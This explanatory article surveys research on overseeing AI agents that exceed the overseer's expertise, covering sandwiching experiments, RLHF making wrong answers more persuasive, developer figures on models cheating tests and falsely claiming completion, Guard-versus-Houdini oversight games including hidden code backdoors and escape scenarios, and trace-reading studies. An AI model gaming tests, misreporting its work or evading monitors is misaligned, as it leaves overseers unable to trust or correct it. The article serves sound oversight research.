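# Human oversight of AI agents in domains beyond the overseer's expertise

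## What does it mean to oversee an agent that knows more than you?

Human oversight of AI means monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks with the aim of sufficiently reducing risk, according to *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. This definition doesn't require the person to be as skilled as the system. Companies now use AI to write software and run business processes, and the person responsible for the result often could not have produced it.

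An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions. Older AI products returned one output per request. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates the difference with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude found suppliers for the speciality drinks that staff wanted. It also lost money, partly because it kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost.

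The overseer is the person who must approve, check, correct or stop an agent's work, or rate it for training. Almost anyone could have caught the mistake with the metal cubes, because comparing two prices takes no training. Oversight becomes difficult when there is an expertise gap, a difference between what the agent can do in a domain and what the overseer can do or judge there. The size of the gap depends on the overseer as much as on the agent. If a nurse and a solicitor receive the same legal memorandum from the same agent, the nurse faces a larger gap.

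Most overseers rely on the trace, which is the record of an agent's steps, stated reasons and tool calls (commands sent to other programs, such as database queries). Software agents produce especially full traces, which *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes as alternating tool calls and their results with commentary in ordinary language. The commentary deserves more caution than the log of commands because the model writes it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, notes that the displayed reasoning is not necessarily the model's full reasoning. Length is also a problem, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes designing traces that inform people without overwhelming them as a critical challenge.

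### The overseer's four jobs

Overseers set the agent's task, approve its actions, check its results and rate its work for training. These jobs call for different knowledge, though one person may do all four.

When setting the task, the overseer decides what the agent should achieve, which data it should use and what limits it should follow. A lack of expertise can cause harm before the agent starts work, because people cannot ask for a safeguard they have never heard of. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) examines this problem in "vibe coding", where a user describes the desired software in everyday language and the system builds it. The user has a goal in mind but cannot fully specify it or verify the resulting software.

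When a human approves an agent's actions as it works, the agent pauses before a step such as deleting a file and asks for permission. Lawyers call this having a human "in the loop", as opposed to "on the loop", where the human watches and may intervene but the agent doesn't wait for consent. Approval can become a formality. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted to approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something", and the study found that people's vigilance varied with the risk and complexity of the task, their trust in the agent, and the time they had.

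Checking results comes at the end, when the overseer accepts the work, rejects it or sends it back. Most people think of this job when they talk about oversight, and much of the research focuses on it.

Rating work for training has the widest consequences. Developers have people judge an AI's output, then train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. A wrong verdict on a finished report harms whoever relies on it, but a wrong rating repeated across many examples teaches the agent to repeat the error, or to produce work that looks good to people who cannot tell whether it is good.

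### An example: the discharge rule

In an invented case, a hospital adopts a new rule for deciding when patients can go home. Its manager, who has no statistical training, asks an agent to find out whether the rule works. The agent compares 1,000 patients from before the change with 1,000 from after it, and correctly reports that readmissions fell from 200 to 170. It does not mention that the number of patients who died at home before any readmission rose from 20 to 60.

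| Outcome | Before the rule | After the rule | In the agent's report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 200 | 170 | Yes |
| Died at home before any readmission | 20 | 60 | No |
| Either bad outcome | 220 | 230 | No |

Patients who die at home cannot be readmitted, so a rise in these deaths can by itself lower readmissions. Statisticians call this a competing risk. No patient appears in both of the first two rows, so the rows can be added together, and the total number of bad outcomes rose from 220 to 230. Even that total makes the rule look better than it is, because it counts a death and a readmission as equally bad.

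The manager can make several checks, and the report would pass all of them. She can compare its figures with the spreadsheet, confirm that each group holds 1,000 patients and that the dates are right, and redo the subtraction. She can also read the trace and see that the agent opened the correct files.

A specialist would start by asking what happened to the patients who did not come back. The answer may be in a civil death register rather than the hospital's admissions data. The specialist would also ask how much of each change chance could explain. With groups of this size, the fall in readmissions is about 1.7 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a random fluctuation), slightly below the conventional threshold of about two. The rise of ten in the total is only about half a standard error, too little to show that bad outcomes as a whole became more common. The only firm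 finding is the rise in deaths, which the agent left out; at about 4.6 standard errors, it is far larger than chance would plausibly produce. Finally, the specialist would ask whether the two groups were alike to begin with, because a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the rule with the effects of season, staffing and who happened to fall ill.

The agent may have overlooked the deaths, or it may have found them and dropped them. The manager sees the same report either way.

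### Doing a task and checking it

People can often check work that they could not do themselves. Finding the password to a locked file may take years, while testing a proposed one takes a second. Much of the hope for overseeing very capable agents depends on checking work being easier than doing it.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes a small, clear example of this kind of oversight. Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could question an AI assistant that had the whole text. One participant's most reliable method was to ask the assistant the question and then demand a quotation from the story that contained the answer, which the participant could look up. Checking the quotation took far less time than reading the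 story would have.

Such a check proves only that the quoted sentence is in the story, and a later passage could still overturn it. The hospital manager has the same problem. She can easily verify that readmissions fell from 200 to 170, but to verify that patients fared better she would have to know which other outcomes matter, and that is a large part of knowing how to do the evaluation. A reader commenting on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, makes the general point that the human may not understand what they want in enough detail "to even ask the right questions", let alone evaluate an answer.

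However, the manager's disadvantage is narrower than it seems. She doesn't know to ask how many patients died at home, but once somebody asks, she can see without any statistics that 60 is worse than 20. An aid that suggested this question would help her more than one that helped her recheck the arithmetic.

### Measures of oversight

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 reports by an agent, of which 20 are wrong. She rejects 15 of the wrong reports, so she catches 75% of the errors. She also rejects 8 of the 80 sound reports, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, which she does with the other 5 wrong reports. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which she does in 87 of the 100 cases.

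None of these figures is enough on its own. An overseer who approves everything gives the right verdict 80 times out of 100, only seven fewer than the careful reviewer, but catches no errors. One who rejects everything catches every error but makes the agent useless. The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the consequences of each. A needless second look at the discharge evaluation might take an afternoon, whereas a miss would leave the rule in force.

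An assessment of oversight should also include the time it takes. Langer and colleagues list the time to resolve a problem and the overseer's cognitive load among the possible metrics, and suggest comparing the system's performance with and without oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the burden of supervision can cancel the benefit of an agent, since its main appeal is that it works alone. If the manager needs a week with a consultant for every evaluation, the agent has no advantage over hiring the consultant to do the work.

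Researchers often also ask people how sure they are, to measure calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. An aid that raises an overseer's confidence more than her accuracy can leave her worse off, because she stops checking sooner.

All of these measures except time and effort require someone who knows which reports were wrong. In ordinary use, the agent knows more than anyone available, so nobody has that knowledge.

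### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on the task at hand. To test such a method, researchers need a task that is beyond the overseer's expertise but whose answers someone else can still mark. Cotra proposed a way to arrange this in her 2021 essay, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental programme called sandwiching.

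The design uses a model whose ability falls between those of two groups of people. The non-experts know what the task is but lack the skill to do it reliably or to supervise the model without help. The experts have that skill. The non-experts work with the model, using the oversight technique being tested, until they are convinced their results are reliable. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then judge how well the non-experts did, using a model supervised by experts as the benchmark. If the technique failed, the researchers revise it and start again. They want a technique that works the first time without experts to fall back on, because no such experts will exist for a sufficiently capable system.

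Bowman and colleagues kept their own trial deliberately simple. They gave people multiple-choice questions and let them consult a chat assistant however they liked. The assistant was a model with 52 billion parameters, which is weak by present standards. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection based largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other came from QuALITY, the reading test with the five-minute limit. The researchers used an answer key in place of live experts.

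| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant working alone, and closed somewhat more than half of the gap to the experts on each test. They did this partly by cross-examining the assistant. Some asked for individual facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between, to expose inconsistencies.

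With the assistant, participants became overconfident on MMLU. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking their accuracy, and their calibration error doubled from 6 points to 12. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to test them. On QuALITY, where participants could look things up in the story, calibration improved.

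The trial was also small and rather favourable to the participants. Each test's results come from four people, after the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well unaided. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which overseers of real agents can't count on. The multiple-choice questions also listed every possible answer, whereas the hospital manager has a finished report and no list of what might be missing from it. The same design can be used for harder tasks and other techniques, such as debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a less expert judge.

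### Who demands human oversight

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recognised human oversight as a critical element of AI governance in its 2019 AI Principles, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* recounts. The most detailed legal demand for it is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, override it, halt the system in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

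Article 14 does not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

Even then, Article 14 may not apply to the hospital's agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent counts as high-risk only if it is one of certain regulated products, is a safety component of one, or is used in one of eight listed areas. An agent that writes evaluations for management could well meet none of these conditions. Where the Act does apply, it requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On a strict reading, our manager would not qualify, and the hospital would have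 to train her or find someone else. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 14 suits agents, because it assumes that people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that they can feasibly halt or reverse its actions. The ability to halt the agent would not have helped the manager, because nothing in the report gave her a reason to use it.

Automated monitoring is different from human oversight, but the two can work together. A monitor is software, often a second AI, that reads an agent's trace and flags what looks important. It can read every line of every trace, which no person will do. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can identify consequential choices that the agent did not bring to the user's attention, and locate the evidence that would let the user verify them. In the hospital, a good monitor might report that the agent had counted readmissions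 as the only outcome, and point to the step where it did so.

Somebody must still decide whether that matters and have the power to suspend the rule. According to Langer and colleagues, effective oversight requires a person with access to the relevant facts, causal power over the system and its effects, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an audit of 63 publicly available artifacts related to agents, found traces far easier to inspect than provisions for recovering from an error or contesting a decision. The audit covers only public material, so companies may have controls that it missed. But if a hospital bought a monitor and gave nobody the authority to act on its warnings, it would have a better record of the deaths without being able to prevent them.

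## Why does checking get harder as the agent's skill passes the overseer's?

An overseer who can do the task herself can check the agent by redoing some of the work. An accountant reviewing a tax return can calculate the tax herself, and if her figure differs from the agent's, she knows something is wrong and roughly where to look. This method becomes less useful as the agent improves, because a growing share of the differences come from her own mistakes.

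Suppose the accountant is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the agent in 70, their mistakes are independent, and they never arrive at the same wrong figure. They will disagree in 37 cases, and the agent will be wrong in 30 of those. If their skill levels are swapped, they still disagree in 37 cases, but the agent is wrong in only 10. Those 10 are all of the agent's mistakes, but the accountant can't tell them from the other 27, in which only she is wrong. If she always insists on her own figure, the accuracy of the returns falls from 90% to 70%.

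She can instead check whether the agent's argument is consistent and cites evidence, and whether the trace supports it. These checks are worthwhile, but a wrong answer can pass all of them, as the hospital's report did.

### The errors that remain

The number of errors an overseer accepts equals the number of tasks times the agent's error rate times the share of errors she misses. If an agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, she accepts 4. If a better agent gets 5 of 100 tasks wrong and she catches 20% of the errors, she also accepts 4.

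An overseer's catch rate can fall sharply even if her skill doesn't decline. Suppose the first agent makes 20 errors, 16 that she can easily spot and 4 that only an expert would see. A better agent makes 1 error of the first kind and 4 of the second, so her catch rate falls from 80% to 20%.

| In 100 tasks | First agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain errors (she catches all) | 16 | 1 |
| Subtle errors (she misses all) | 4 | 4 |
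| Share of errors caught | 80% | 20% |
| Errors accepted | 4 | 4 |

The calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that she reviews every task, that somebody fixes or discards whatever she catches, that all errors do equal damage, and that both agents get the same kind of work. The last assumption is optimistic, since people tend to give a better agent harder and more important jobs. The crucial assumption is that improvement removes the plain errors first. If both kinds of error had fallen by the same proportion, the better agent would make 4 plain errors and 1 subtle one, and she would still catch 80% of them and accept only one.

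The better agent is still worth having, because it produces 95 correct results out of 100 where the first produced 80. But the overseer's review has lost most of its value. If she takes half an hour to read each task, she spends 50 hours on either agent's work, and finds 16 errors with the first agent but only one with the second. Her review also gives her a less accurate estimate of the second agent's error rate. She found 16 of the first agent's 20 errors, but she finds only one of the second's five, and could reasonably conclude that it is almost perfect and that she can read less carefully. An overseer who rarely finds errors may also get worse at looking for them.

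### Training on human approval

Training on people's ratings is one reason to expect obvious errors to disappear first. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. Errors that raters notice lower the first model's reward, so training tends to remove them, while errors that raters miss go unpenalized. An answer that hides a flaw also scores higher than one that shows it, so training can make the remaining errors more convincing even if the model has no intention to deceive.

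In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people, using two tasks with known answers. One was QuALITY, the reading test from the sandwiching trial, with the options for each question cut down to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and argued for it. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, where a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test.

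For the reading task, the researchers tried two predictors of human ratings. One was trained on people's verdicts on this kind of argument, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a predictor, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. They chose this substitute because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program.

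They then gave people outputs from before and after the training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five freelancers experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes for each argument. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes for each program, and could write and run their own tests.

| | Reading, task-specific ratings | Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | Programming |
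|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that its wrong answers to the same questions became more persuasive. In the first column, the evaluators did worse than chance.

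The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their tests, which wrong programs now often passed. On the reading task, the trained model fabricated more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model gave more right answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval ratings were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

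The models in this study had seven billion parameters and would look very weak today. The time limits were short, and the programming reward was cruder than a commercial developer would probably use. Later evidence comes from far stronger models but measures something different. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, collects figures from developers' own reports on coding tasks that cannot be completed. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The tendency to present failure as success therefore persists in stronger models. But these figures don't measure how many people would have believed the claims, and Bowkis and colleagues think many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, though they expect this to change as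 agents take on work that is harder to verify.

They also warn of errors that reviewers miss because no human colleague would make them. An agent designing a test of whether a model is secretly scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer whose experience is with human mistakes has little reason to check the file name.

### How fast does oversight fail?

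In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the size of the skill gap. They had language models compete as a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight.

The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). The Guard has an even chance when the ratings are equal and one chance in eleven when it is 400 points behind. The researchers gave every model separate Guard and Houdini ratings in each game, then compared these with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they took as a rough measure of general ability.

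There are four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the Guard judges a debate between two Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a working program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides who wins.

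| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for some help. Engels and colleagues assumed that a trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and they chose the number of links that gave the best result. Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply, and two links that each hold 90% of the time will both hold only 81% of the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened. Debate's 51.7% is only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who picks at random is right half the time, so debate is not a real exception.

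The reasons for failure varied between games. In Debate, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at persuading a judge, which is encouraging for oversight. The results in Backdoor Code were less encouraging because general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors. More capable attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

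I would not read the percentages as forecasts for human overseers. No person played Guard, and nobody knows what rating a hospital manager would have on this scale. The researchers calculated the figures from lines fitted to the games, without observing a full chain of overseers. The Houdinis were also following instructions to defeat oversight, which ordinary agents usually don't have.

In the model behind the estimates, oversight keeps getting harder only while extra intelligence still gives the agent an advantage. On simple tasks that advantage can run out, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. On a task like that, an agent far cleverer than its overseer is no harder to supervise than one slightly cleverer.

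### When the experts disagree

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have a right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may differ. Calculating a tax bill is a crisp task, as is solving a programming problem with a full set of tests. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, since almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, so a panel of the best reviewers of the day would have approved a paper that assumed it.

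Many proposals for scalable oversight split a hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can check, then combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not work for fuzzy tasks, because some of the pieces will be fuzzy too. For example, judging whether the discharge rule worked requires a count of readmissions, a count of deaths and a decision about whether the two groups of patients were similar enough to compare. A clerk could check the counts, but good statisticians might disagree about whether the groups were comparable, and the overall answer depends on that.

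Combining separately checked pieces into one conclusion is also difficult. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a system is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If their faults are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in five. An overseer who checked each study separately and found nothing wrong would still not know which number to believe. The problem is likely to be worse when copies of one agent wrote all ten, because the copies share their training and so may share their mistakes.

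The paper argues for this but doesn't test it experimentally, and it accepts that splitting a task is still useful whenever the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. How often that is true of fuzzy research tasks is an open question. The paper is also mainly concerned with a special case, research into whether future AI systems are safe, where a mistaken approval could do damage before anyone could correct it. Most fields have a chance to catch mistakes later, as the hospital could by reviewing its deaths again next year.

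### More work than anyone can read

Agents are fast as well as skilled. Suppose the better agent from the earlier calculation completes 1,000 tasks in the time the overseer needs to read 100. It makes 50 errors, of which about 5 fall in her sample, and she catches one. If the hospital or company accepts everything she hasn't read, 49 errors get through, compared with 4 if the agent had completed only the 100 tasks she could read.

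Mathematicians faced this problem on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model had produced them. The list of summaries alone ran to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even skimming it overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and a computer had formally verified only one.

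OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on the same construction. It also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the fault, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't show how many of the papers are wrong, because they reflect only the errors that somebody has found.

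Readability varied as much as reliability. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt described some of the texts as AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. These specialists were reading work in or near their own subjects, so the expertise gap did not come from choosing an unqualified overseer.

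### Where checking stays easy

An obvious objection is that checking can be far easier than doing. Someone who can't work out the password to a locked file can still test a password by trying it. The objection is strong in mathematics, where authors can write proofs in the programming language Lean in enough detail for software to check every step. Whoever runs the check doesn't need to understand the argument or trust the person or machine that wrote it.

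One striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. The Fields Medal winner James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, and Alpöge said that Claude had gone beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof could still be checked reliably despite its length and difficulty.

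Even with a certificate, people still have to check that the right statement was proved. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim is the famous problem. In this case, the reviewers had a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The expert therefore has to be sure of only one statement, while the software checks the 17 million lines.

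The certificate also doesn't cover the version of the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a proof of this fact that used the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the argument in Lean. At x = 0, the original expression equals 1, but this factorisation gives −1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Lean accepted it, but the written proof still contained the error.

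Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. At one step the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues say the code gives no assurance that the paper is right, but they do not say the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters a good deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, but hardly at all to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

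About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean versions by late November. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the proofs. One of the October results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, simplified a number theorist's work by removing some technical difficulties. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the proof had not yet been verified, and the number theorist told the newspaper that he did not know whether anyone understood it "even today".

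Outside mathematics, certificates are usually partial. Software tests certify that a program gives the right output only in the cases somebody thought to include. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training on two easy tests produced code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed the full set. For the hospital's report, software could certify the arithmetic, but it could certify that patients fared better only if an expert had first defined "better" exactly.

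## How often do people catch an agent's errors by reading its record of work?

When no software can verify an agent's result, the overseer usually has to read the trace. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files, produces a fairly typical one. The trace starts with a plan, which the user can edit. As the agent works, it adds a line of text for each action, a summary for each group of actions, and regular screenshots of the web pages it visits. The user can watch the browser live or take control of it, and the agent asks permission before doing anything irreversible. The trace ends with an answer and a summary of how the agent reached it. Other agents also cite their sources.

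Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in this agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

### Errors in plain view

In the opening study, participants gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, step in, or try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

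One participant made a mistake with the pizza order by trusting the log. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log recorded three items going into the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The agent failed the aquarium task mostly because it made assumptions. In six attempts it could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents pay different prices. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. For the Seattle Children's Museum, the same agent consistently made the opposite assumption. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to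 have taken whichever path needed fewer clicks.

These figures count wrong results, and some people noticed a problem but accepted the result anyway. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought that was good enough. Another saw that it had left the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". The researchers also chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the figures do not measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

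### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries to go alongside it. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions.

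Participants then judged finished answers as correct or incorrect, or said they had too little information to tell. The researchers accepted this third verdict as valid on some tasks. Each summary came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary | Sound verdicts on wrong answers | Sound verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
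| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The difference between 39% and 65% is six verdicts out of 23. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One added that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a sensible plan can still go wrong in a single step. The description "Open the staff directory, find each person's page, note the year they joined" fits the work even if the agent noted the wrong year.

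Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong, and follows a sensible plan in all 80 successes and 15 of the 20 failures. An overseer who sees a sensible plan should lower her estimate of the chance of error from 20% to about 16%. The plan is evidence of success, but much weaker evidence than the participants seem to have assumed. It becomes weaker still as agents improve, if they stop making bad plans before they stop making mistakes in execution.

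Visible evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed all the information they would have used themselves. But participants struggled when a summary left out the process. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. On average they liked the full trace least, but those asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first.

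The specification could show what the agent had failed to find, which is hard to learn from a list of actions. One participant said the other two summaries conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

### Faster and surer, but no better at finding errors

In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant action and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

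People gave the right verdict on 73% of answers with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. The paper doesn't report how many errors people caught, but readers can calculate the number from its averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
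| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught just over half the errors with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from no longer rejecting right answers.

The paper reports these differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, reduced slightly for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, giving a *g* of −0.65. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be a large saving of time or none. Across all the answers, participants saved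 only 12 seconds on average (*g* = −0.29). The effect on accuracy was *g* = 0.18.

The effect on confidence was larger when people missed an error, at 0.85, though the interval barely excludes zero and people missed only 11 errors with each interface. With the ordinary trace, people felt less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so an organization could catch some errors by sending hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, people were about equally sure of both, so hesitation no longer helped identify the wrong answers.

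The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand and deliberately based it on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a tick. A working product would have to generate the checklist automatically, which could add more mistakes.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could verify individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. The hospital manager had the same difficulty with her report.

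None of these tasks involved much of an expertise gap. Anyone can look up the price of an aquarium ticket, and many participants in the last study did the task themselves in the browser, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have hidden a difference between the two interfaces. Participants also knew they were supposed to judge whether each answer was right, and several said they would put in less effort in everyday life. An overseer who cannot redo the work would probably catch fewer than 13 errors in 24, but the study did not test that.

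### How developers check code in practice

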